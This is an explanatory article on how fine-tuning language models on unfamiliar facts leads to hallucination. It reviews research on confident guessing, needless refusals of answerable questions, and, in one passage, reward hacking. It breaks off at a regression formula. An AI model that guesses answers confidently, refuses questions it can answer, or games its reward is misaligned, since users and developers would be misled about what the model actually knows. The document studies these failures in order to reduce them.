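# Fine-tuning language models on unfamiliar facts and its effect on hallucination

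## How language models store facts and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps until the probabilities fit a body of text, and the model learns facts in the process. A model that has fitted enough sentences about France assigns "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is", so it can name the capital without consulting a document. Researchers call such facts parametric knowledge because they are stored in the weights, which are also called parameters.

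Language models also produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations. One suspected source is fine-tuning, a late stage of training in which developers show the model questions together with the answers they want. Some of those answers contain facts the model did not learn earlier. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learns such facts slowly and gives more wrong answers to other questions as it learns them.

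### Pre-training, fine-tuning and two other ways to supply a fact

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. At each position in a very large collection of text, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The procedure then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The result is a base model, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes as an approximation to the distribution of its training text.

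A base model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Given "Where is Paris located?", it may well produce a second quiz question. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to answer. Developers take a set of prompts much smaller than the pretraining data, pair each with a target answer written by a person or another model, and train on the targets with the same next-token loss used in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues used 6,142 question-answer pairs, with 128 pairs per step, so each epoch (one pass through the whole set) took 48 steps. They trained for 50 epochs, long enough for the model to reproduce every target.

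Continued pre-training gives an existing model further next-token training on new documents, usually before any supervised fine-tuning. One of its main purposes is to update the model's knowledge. Its learning rate, which scales each weight change, tends to vary over the run, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally keeps the rate fixed.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search system finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input before the model answers. The model can use a new fact from those documents for that question but does not retain it afterwards.

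### One training step on two facts

Two questions from Gekhman and colleagues show what a fine-tuning step does. One is "Where is Paris located?", with the target "France", and the other is "Where is Benedict located?", with the target "Hubbard County". Before fine-tuning, their model, Google's mid-sized PaLM 2-S, never answered the Benedict question correctly. Its attempts included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. All four are American states, so the model had learned the right sort of place but not the specific one.

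The model computes a raw score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the target token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its reply. The other 0.4 goes to other continuations, such as a full sentence beginning "Paris is" or a new quiz question. The loss is about 0.5. The training step pushes "France" up by 0.4 units and lowers the alternatives by the same total. The model already knew the fact, and it mostly learns to reply with a bare place name.

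For Benedict, suppose that "Louisiana" has a probability of 0.30, "New Mexico" 0.15, and "Hubbard" one in ten thousand. The loss is now about 9.2, and the push on "Hubbard" is close to the largest possible. "Louisiana" goes down by 0.30 units and "New Mexico" by 0.15. "County" is easy to predict after "Hubbard", so nearly all of the correction falls on a single token.

That one correction teaches the model the same answer format as the Paris example and ties "Hubbard" to Benedict. It also rewards a specific answer where the model's probability was spread thinly over several guesses, so it may teach the model to answer whether or not it has the fact. This last effect depends on the target. In a training set where half the examples were unfamiliar, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the target of every unfamiliar example with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then declined to answer about 41%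 of the test questions, whereas the model trained on the original targets had answered all of them.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, write the step in a more general form. They treat the model's store of facts as one large matrix W that links a subject to an answer. A step on a new fact adds

ΔW = η (u − ū) kᵀ

where η is the learning rate, u is the direction in the model's internal space that stands for the target answer, ū is the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts, and k is the internal representation of the subject. The bracket is the Benedict arithmetic again, toward "Hubbard" and away from the present mixture of states. The k matters for everything else the model has stored, because a town whose representation resembles Benedict's receives part of the push as well. On their account this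 is how old answers get lost. The rival view blames the habit of answering, and the two views lead to different remedies.

Models also learn format and facts at different times during fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts. The model came close to perfect accuracy on the familiar training questions in the first one or two epochs, and only then began to reproduce the unfamiliar facts. A likely reason is that all 16,000 examples teach the same format, while each unfamiliar fact appears in only one example.

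### Testing what a model can state

Most of the experiments use closed-book question answering, in which the model answers short factual questions from its weights alone. Gekhman and colleagues took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions generated from entries in the Wikidata knowledge base using templates such as "Where was [E] born?" and "Who is [E] married to?"

Exact-match grading counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer as written, so it sometimes rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that this rule had marked wrong. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were correct but more or less detailed than the reference. Exact match therefore slightly understates a model's accuracy, though the error should matter less when comparing two models graded by the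 same rule.

Whether a model appears to know a fact also depends on how the tester generates its answers. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. Temperature sampling divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, converts them to probabilities, and draws tokens at random according to those probabilities. A T below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. At T = 0.5, this squares each probability and rescales, so three candidates at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Repeated sampling can produce a correct answer that greedy decoding never does.

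Even greedy answers can change with the prompt. Because a base model needs to see the format, Gekhman and colleagues put four example questions with answers before each test question. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, PaLM 2-S sometimes gave Punta Gorda (correct) and sometimes Belmopan, depending on which examples it was shown. Because one reply is weak evidence about what a model can state, their sorting method, SliCK, uses 170 replies per question and classifies a fact as Unknown only if none of them is right.

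Researchers usually report changes in accuracy in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A fall from 40% to 30% is ten percentage points, but it means the model gives a quarter fewer correct answers.

### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, which attention layers and feed-forward layers add to. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at the end of "Where is Benedict located?" can include both the name and the fact that the question asks for a place. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and add whatever their weights associate with the vector there. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a feed-forward layer that combines "Michael"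 and "Jordan" and then adds information about the person.

The best-known evidence for this picture comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, in two matrices. Each row of the first matrix is a key, which detects a pattern in the input vector. The matching row of the second is a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the input fits the key. Geva and colleagues randomly sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in these texts, and the students found at least one for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such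 as television shows. In the upper layers, the values also favoured tokens that actually came after the pattern far more often than chance would predict, though for only a few per cent of the keys.

A stored fact is a sum of many small contributions. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every value that went into it. Most of these contributions serve other facts too, so changing the model for one fact can affect others.

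Kaplan and colleagues tested the roles of attention and feed-forward layers by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 while allowing only some of its weights to change. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned the answer format and reached 95% accuracy on the familiar training questions, but it learned only 1% of the unfamiliar facts. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, it learned 94% of the unfamiliar facts, almost the same as when they trained all the weights. The separation was weaker in two larger models, the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 and Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Training the whole attention block in these models added enough new facts to be harmful, so Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to one part of it.

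Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) report somewhat conflicting results in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, which examines where models read out the facts they already have. They scrambled the subject of a sentence, restored one component at a time to its original state, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. The early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, while the early attention layers mattered most in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The evidence on Qwen was mixed, since a second method, cutting off those attention layers, barely changed the result, and it took a third, more drastic method to confirm the finding. Both groups worked on the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen 2.5. If both are right, a model can read an old fact largely through one set of weights while fine-tuning writes a new one into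 another.

### Three things called hallucination

The word "hallucination" covers several kinds of error, and few authors say which they mean. For *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate confident errors from admissions of uncertainty, but only four reported having done so. Three meanings matter for the effects of fine-tuning.

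**Factual forgetting** occurs when a fine-tuned model wrongly answers a question it could answer before. Kaplan and colleagues define hallucination this way and measure it directly, using facts that the base model answered correctly every time and that never appear in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues use the same definition but measure it indirectly, through accuracy on a whole test set. They argue that questions the base model could not answer stay unanswerable, because the training and test sets share no subjects or answers, so any difference between two fine-tuned models must come from questions the base model could answer. In support of this, no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. Their measure cannot show whether a lost answer is gone from the weights or only harder to bring out. To test this, Kim and colleagues propose rewording the question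 about ten times and checking whether any version recovers the answer.

**Guessing** is making up an answer to a question that the model never could answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also derive a lower bound on such errors in base models for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear exactly once, a well-fitted base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Closed-book accuracy barely reflects changes in guessing, because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. A fine-tuned model could go from declining such questions to answering all of them without losing accuracy on the test.

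**An unsupported claim in long text** is a statement, in a biography for example, that reliable sources do not support. An older, related use of "hallucination" refers to a summary that departs from its source document. Exact match cannot grade a page of prose, so researchers usually have another language model judge the text, and that model also makes mistakes. The resulting count includes both forgotten facts and guesses. Gekhman and colleagues used only short answers because they could grade them more reliably, and they warned that their proposal to filter unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data still needed testing on long text.

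## The conjecture, from 2021 on, that fine-tuning teaches models to guess

The conjecture predates the controlled experiments. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, argued that a model trained to copy people will be overconfident wherever those people know more than it does. Behaviour cloning trains a model to give higher probability to what a demonstrator did in recorded examples, and supervised fine-tuning on written answers is one case of it. A model is miscalibrated when its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

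Suppose the demonstrator has some information h that the model lacks. To copy the demonstrator's action x, the model has to average over everything h might be:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Drawing an action from this sum is the same as drawing one value of h from the model's prior beliefs and then acting as a person who had observed that value would. In the Benedict example, the person who wrote "Hubbard County" knew the place and wrote it without hesitation. The model has only a spread of guesses, with Louisiana at the top, so its best imitation is to pick one and write it just as confidently. Gao worried most that the model gives no sign when it is guessing. Developers can try to put everything the demonstrator knew into the prompt, but much of that knowledge is implicit, and the model fills in anything they forget with a guess. He expected the problem to persist in much more capable models,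 because the training objective never rewards calibration.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead developer of ChatGPT, brought the idea to a wider audience in a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to the AI news site The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads from the graph. If the training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns only the behaviour of giving the right answer. If the question is about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and "Solo" is not in the graph, the model learns to answer without knowing.

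That same month, Goldberg (2023) expanded on Schulman's argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. He limited it to questions the model must answer truthfully from its own knowledge, so it doesn't apply when the prompt contains the source text, as in summarising, or when the user wants fiction.

### The argument in steps

1. An annotator writes a correct answer that the model does not know. Annotators can't see what the model knows, so a fine-tuning set of any size will probably contain such answers.
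2. The loss falls when the model gives that answer more probability, whether or not the model has any basis for it. Probability spent on "I don't know" is wasted, because the target is something else.
3. Nothing in the data separates this example from one whose answer the model did know. Both pair a question with a specific, confident reply.
4. The model therefore learns a rule that fits both examples, which is to answer questions of this kind with something specific and of the right type. Given a new question whose answer it lacks, it makes one up.

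The argument depends most on its fourth step. Goldberg saw two possible outcomes when a model trains on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorise that one question-answer pair, which he thought harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise from the pair, in which case it can only learn to make things up. He said the argument "provably holds", but which outcome occurs, and how often, depends on how neural networks generalise, which only experiments can settle.

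Among other objections in the comments under his note, one reader argued that Schulman's picture assumes a fixed store of facts. If fine-tuning changes all the weights, training on the Han Solo question also teaches the model what the film is called, much as pre-training would. That is true of the one question, and it amounts to Goldberg's case of memorising, but it doesn't help with the next unfamiliar film.

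Another reader pointed to OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, which Schulman co-wrote. There, supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated less than both base models and models trained further with reinforcement learning. This is weaker counter-evidence than it looks, because the InstructGPT measure counted invented information in tasks such as summarising, where the facts are in the prompt. Goldberg had excluded those tasks from his argument.

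Schulman and Goldberg both applied the conjecture to a practice that was spreading in early 2023, fine-tuning a small open model on the outputs of a larger proprietary one. The larger model knows more facts, so it acts like an over-informed annotator in nearly every factual example, and the small model should learn to hallucinate more. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this practice by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the models as competitive with ChatGPT. In targeted tests, though, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the imitation data did not cover heavily, and their accuracy on a set of factual questions began to fall as the data grew. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its facts, as the conjecture would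 suggest. But Gudibande and colleagues did not separate the answers the small models already knew from those they didn't, so their results can't show that the unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy.

### The opposite error

By the same reasoning, fine-tuning should also cause needless refusals. If the target answer is "I don't know" but the model knows the answer, training teaches it to withhold that answer. Gao described the general case, in which a model that knows more than its demonstrator gathers information it doesn't need so that its decisions come out no better than the demonstrator's. He thought this less dangerous than false confidence, though it could lead developers to underestimate the model. Goldberg pointed out that a model fine-tuned on GPT's answers may learn to decline questions that it could answer but GPT couldn't.

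Annotators therefore can't fix the problem by adding a fixed share of "I don't know" answers, since they don't know which questions should get them. Models, however, seemed able to estimate whether they knew an answer, at least for simple questions. Schulman proposed using supervised examples to show a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each, to teach it when to do so. Goldberg added that the supervised examples have to come first, because reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it. He suggested a high score for a correct answer, a lower one for declining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, and warned that this is hard to get right.

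Gao was more doubtful about reinforcement learning. It rewards calibration in principle, but a model can also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, in ways that are harder to foresee than overconfidence. He hoped for a penalty that would be small for corrections to a model's confidence and large for all other changes. The standard penalty at the time did not distinguish between the two.

### What the argument predicts

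If fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a habit of guessing, the model should also guess more on unrelated questions. For example, a model fine-tuned on the locations of obscure towns should become more likely to invent birthplaces and spouses. To explain factual forgetting as well, the conjecture must assume that a model that has learned to answer regardless of what it knows also uses its stored facts less when it has them. That is plausible if the model can't tell its knowledge from its guesses, and much less plausible if it can.

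If the conjecture is right, an unfamiliar fact about a person with an ordinary name should do about as much harm as one about a random string of letters, because both teach the model to answer without knowing. On the rival view, new facts mostly disturb stored facts about similar subjects, so familiar-looking names should do more harm than random strings.

If fine-tuning teaches models to guess, replacing every unfamiliar answer with "I don't know" should repair the harm, since the training no longer teaches guessing. But this is a weak test of whether guessing or disturbed storage is to blame, because relabelling also removes the new facts from the training data. Both explanations therefore predict less damage.

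Goldberg's remark about memorising suggests that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts could do harm early, before the model has memorised much. If memorising a pair is harmless in itself, the harm should come from whatever the model generalises from those facts.

### Experiments on what models answer when they do not know

The first direct test of the guessing argument among these works came from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They gave step 4 an exact form. Let D be the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, each with a question and a training signal s, such as a target answer. The model can't link these questions to their answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning one distribution of answers to use for all of them:

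P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, s) over the examples in D

Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" because it doesn't depend on the question. In a multiple-choice test where the unfamiliar targets are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the best blind guess gives each letter a probability of 0.25, for an average loss of about 1.39. If the unfamiliar targets are split evenly between B and C, giving each of those two a probability of 0.5 cuts the loss to about 0.69. They hypothesize that fine-tuned models learn the blind guess and fall back on it when later asked unfamiliar questions.

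They tested it on the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model from 2023, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, and TriviaQA, which asks for short trivia answers. They measured how familiar each question was by prompting the base model with a few examples and checking its answers. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 0.70. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than six of 12 sampled answers were wrong. The TriviaQA standard is much looser than SliCK's standard for Unknown, since it includes questions the base model answered correctly in five of 12 tries.

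For MMLU they built two training sets, each half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In one, all the targets were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the familiar targets were spread evenly but every unfamiliar target was B or C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions grew less familiar, the model trained on the even set moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, while the model trained on the skewed set moved toward half B and half C. The skewed set is more informative because a model with no idea of the answer might spread its probability evenly without having learned to do so in fine-tuning, but would have no such reason to prefer B and C.

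On TriviaQA, a model fine-tuned on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model whose unfamiliar targets had all been changed to "I don't know" declined more often instead. Kang and colleagues also trained a model on the same number of "I don't know" targets, apparently placed without regard to familiarity. It declined about equally often whether or not the question was familiar, which meant refusing questions it could have answered, so the placement of the refusals matters as well as their number.

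They then used reinforcement learning on models they had already trained to answer part of the time and decline part of the time, as Goldberg had advised. A correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. Declining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. If p is the chance that an answer is right, answering scores 5p − 3 on average. A random guess among four letters therefore averages −1.75, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. When declining scores 0, answering is better on average only if the model is more than 60% likely to be right. The models behaved accordingly on unfamiliar questions, guessing when declining scored −3 and declining when it scored 0.

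Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and people can't score enough long texts, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the scores. Kang and colleagues showed that reward models also guess when an answer is unfamiliar. They trained reward models to label answers correct or incorrect, with familiar examples split evenly between the two. When the unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers, the reward model tended to label any unfamiliar answer correct, and when they were all incorrect, it tended to label any such answer incorrect.

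When a reward model is used to reduce hallucination, wrongly approving invented claims does more harm than wrongly rejecting true ones. The first mistake trains the main model to invent more, while the second mostly makes it say less. Kang and colleagues therefore built a "conservative" reward model, trained on scored answers from the same base model it was built on. That base model's answers on unfamiliar topics were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores on those topics. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Those texts included true claims that Llama 2 could not check, and the resulting reward model greatly overrated answers on unfamiliar topics.

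They tried both reward models on two tasks, writing short biographies and describing the premises of films and books. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples per task. The labels came from FActScore, an automated system that splits a text into single claims and checks each one using retrieved documents. It gave +2 for a true claim and −3 for a false one. The same system then graded the final models on about 5,000 new prompts per task.

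| Training method | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

A model can raise its share of true claims by writing less, so the counts matter as well. The model trained with the conservative reward model produced at least as many true claims as the supervised one and far fewer false ones, but it became vaguer on obscure topics. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy, while the conservative one described a series of short films with puppets. FActScore relies on GPT-3.5, so GPT-3.5's errors affect the percentages, though they should affect all three methods.

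Kang and colleagues give good evidence that a model's wrong answers follow the targets attached to its unfamiliar training examples, and that changing those targets changes the answers. They give much less evidence about factual forgetting. They did not compare their models with one fine-tuned only on familiar examples, so they could not measure how many previously correct answers the models lost because of the unfamiliar ones. To explain lost facts, the guessing argument must assume that learning to guess on unfamiliar questions affects answers to familiar ones. Their models treated the two kinds of question differently, which counts against this assumption, because a model that can tell them apart can learn to guess only on the unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues say their account covers only wholly unfamiliar questions, and that they have no good description of partly familiar ones.

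### The 2025 version, about how tests are scored

Kalai and colleagues also hold that training teaches models to guess, but they give a different cause, and their account starts before fine-tuning. They derive a lower bound on a base model's errors that holds even when the training text has none. To do this, they compare writing a true statement with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge if a statement counts as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Roughly, the model's rate of false statements must then be at least twice its error rate as a judge. For birthdays that follow no pattern and that the model never saw, the judge does little better than chance, so nearly all the birthdays the model states will be wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know",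 but then it would no longer fit its training text. This also contradicts what the reader of Goldberg's note took as agreed, that pre-training doesn't teach models to make things up.

Later training should be able to remove many of these errors by teaching the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because most benchmarks, like closed-book accuracy, give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. They compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so developers who optimise for leaderboards end up with models that guess. Kang and colleagues had already trained models with an equivalent rule on a small scale. Their reward was +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong answer or a refusal, which becomes the one-and-zero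 rule after adding three and dividing by five, and the models trained with it guessed.

The fine-tuning argument depends on a gap between what the annotator knows and what the model knows, which developers could in principle close by choosing different training answers. The scoring argument does not depend on this gap, because a developer could remove every unfamiliar fact from the fine-tuning data and still produce a model that guesses, if later training or model selection rewards accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising admissions of uncertainty, and they think that adding more specialised hallucination tests would achieve little. Their argument concerns questions a model cannot answer. It does not explain why a model would lose an answer it already had, since that would lower its score under both the current and the proposed scoring.

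## The 2024 experiment that measured slow learning and rising error

Kang and colleagues had shown that a fine-tuned model's guesses follow the targets of its unfamiliar training examples, but they did not measure how those examples affect what the model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues, from the Technion in Israel and Google Research, set out to measure this in a paper released in May 2024 and presented that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They planned to build many versions of one fine-tuning set, all the same size, and change only the share of facts that the model did not know. Differences between the resulting models should then come from that share. This required determining, for each question, whether the model knew the answer.

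### Sorting facts by sampling the model's answers

SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) sorts question-answer pairs by P_Correct(q, a; M, T), the probability that model M gives the correct answer a to question q when it is prompted with a random set of solved example questions and decodes at temperature T.

To estimate P_Correct, Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten different prompts for every question. Each prompt included four solved questions of the same type, so a question about where a town is located came after four others of the form "Where is X located?" For each prompt, the model gave one greedy answer (T = 0) and 16 sampled answers at T = 0.5, for a total of ten greedy and 160 sampled answers per question. P_Correct at T = 0 is the fraction of the ten greedy answers that are right, and P_Correct at T > 0 is the fraction of the 160 sampled answers that are right. These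 two numbers determine which of the four categories a question belongs to.

| Category | Condition on P_Correct | Example, with the correct answer | What the base model answered | Share of EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | equals 1 at T = 0 | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes in every greedy answer | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | between 0 and 1 at T = 0 | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy answers varied between Belmopan and Punta Gorda | 23% |
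| WeaklyKnown | 0 at T = 0, above 0 at T > 0 | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | Greedy answers included film director and actor; sampled answers included musician and journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | 0 at every temperature | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy answers included Louisiana and New Mexico; sampled answers included Washington and Texas | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues sort facts mainly by the model's greedy answers because they think a model that knows a fact should state it consistently. One right answer among 160 samples is enough to make a fact WeaklyKnown rather than Unknown. They reason that a model which sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. But some WeaklyKnown facts are probably lucky guesses, especially where few answers are plausible. Asked about Scott McGrew, the model answered film director, actor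 and musician as well as journalist, which looks a lot like guessing common jobs for people with Wikidata entries.

The method takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 170 answers per question, or more than 15 million answers to label the dataset, which implies about 90,000 questions. The labels also apply only to the model that was sampled, so a developer who switches to a different base model has to sample all the answers again.

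### How much the Unknown label shows

A fact can be labelled Unknown by chance even if the model sometimes gives the right answer. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right and the samples are independent, the chance that all 160 are wrong is about 20% (0.99^160). At a 2% chance per sample, it is about 4%. An Unknown label therefore means roughly that the model gives the right answer less than 2% of the time under these sampling conditions. The low temperature also makes rare answers less likely to appear. If the right answer is a single token that is a tenth as likely as the model's most likely token at T = 1, it is only a hundredth as likely at T = 0.5.

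The best evidence for the Unknown label is that models rarely answered the Unknown test questions correctly even after fine-tuning. No fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of them right, and most got under 2%. If the original model had held many of those facts but couldn't produce them, fine-tuning on other questions should have brought out more of them.

Gekhman and colleagues also compared SliCK with P(True), a score from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In that paper, researchers at Anthropic had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, and found that larger models were well calibrated on this kind of question when it came in the right format. Gekhman and colleagues instead showed the model the reference answer and labelled a fact Unknown if the model's probability that the answer was true fell below a threshold, which they varied.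 When both methods labelled the same share of test questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the ones P(True) had chosen, so SliCK was better at identifying unknown facts. SliCK became less accurate with fewer than ten prompts per question, so the extra sampling does help. The comparison covers a single mid-sized base model, and P(True) might do better on a larger one.

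Later work shows that a model can store an answer it never gives. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three open models at temperature 1. This gives a model far more chances to answer correctly than SliCK does, yet for 56% of the questions every sampled answer was wrong. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct, and added the true answer to the list of candidates. In 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those with no correct sample, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one. SliCK would label nearly all of these facts Unknown.

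The problem may be larger for newer models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply a missing name after reading the article's text up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Letting them reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had missed.

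Those figures don't translate directly into SliCK's categories. Calderon and colleagues required a model to answer four versions of each question correctly more often than not, including two with subject and object swapped. In SliCK, one correct answer in 170 is enough to move a fact out of Unknown, so many of their recall failures would count as WeaklyKnown or MaybeKnown. They also found that smaller models store fewer facts, so PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized model from 2023, probably lacked most of what SliCK labelled Unknown. For a 2026 model, the label is weaker evidence that a fact is missing from the weights. Training on a fact labelled Unknown might only give the model a new way to recall something it had already stored, and the 2024 experiment can't show whether that does the same harm.

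### The design

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset introduced in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021). It covers 24 common Wikidata relations, such as place of birth and headquarters, and leaves out relations with only a few possible answers, such as gender. A model therefore can't score well by choosing between two or three options.

Gekhman and colleagues used 19 of the 24 relations. Twelve appeared in both the fine-tuning data and the main test set. They reserved the other seven for a second test set, to see whether any damage from fine-tuning would extend to types of question not used in training. The training questions included "Where is X located?", and the reserved ones included "Who founded X?" All the facts were real. The researchers had considered inventing some to guarantee that they were new, but worried that a model might treat invented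 facts differently.

Each version of the fine-tuning set had 6,142 examples. The share of Unknown examples ranged from 0% to 100% across versions, and the rest came from the three Known categories. Gekhman and colleagues evaluated each model at early stopping and at convergence. Early stopping was the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate development set, which came after five to ten epochs (240 to 480 training steps). Convergence came after 50 epochs (2,400 steps), when the model reproduced every training answer.

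Because the dataset size is fixed, every Unknown example takes the place of a Known one. If accuracy falls as X rises, the cause may be harm from the Unknown examples or the loss of the Known ones. To separate these explanations, Gekhman and colleagues trained a second model for each mixture on the same data, deleting the Unknown examples without replacing them. A set that was 25% Unknown shrank to about 4,600 examples, all Known. If Unknown examples have no effect, the two models should score the same.

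### Late learning and late harm

PaLM 2-S learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. In every mixture, it reproduced most of the Known training answers at early stopping but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. It learned all the rest over the remaining 40 or more epochs. Gekhman and colleagues define the model's "struggle" with new facts only as slow convergence. They took the slower learning as support for the view that language models get most of their facts from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use what they have.

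Test accuracy peaked at early stopping, then declined as the model learned the Unknown examples. When half the training examples were Unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. The drop was larger when the share of Unknown examples was higher.

At early stopping, deleting the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy, so mixtures with many Unknown examples must have scored lower at that point because they had fewer Known ones. At convergence, models trained on the full mixtures did worse than those trained on the Known part alone, and the gap widened in proportion to the Unknown share. The models trained only on Known examples lost very little accuracy between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch. This comparison is the strongest causal evidence in the paper. It rules out long training alone as the cause of the gap, since long training on Known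 facts was nearly harmless, and a shortage of Known examples, since both models in each pair had the same ones.

If memorising were harmless, as Goldberg thought, the damage should have appeared early. Instead, the model was most accurate early on, and its accuracy fell while it was memorising the unfamiliar answers. The guessing account could still be right if a habit of answering without knowledge takes many epochs to form and grows as the model gives the unfamiliar targets more probability. But memorising is at least not harmless, and any explanation has to account for why accuracy falls as the model learns the new facts.

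### Fitting a straight line to the damage

To put numbers on the trend, Gekhman and colleagues recorded three things after every epoch for every mixture: test accuracy, how many Known training examples the model had learned, and how many Unknown ones. They then fitted a linear regression, which finds the straight-line formula that comes closest to all the observations:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ 6,142) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ 6,142)

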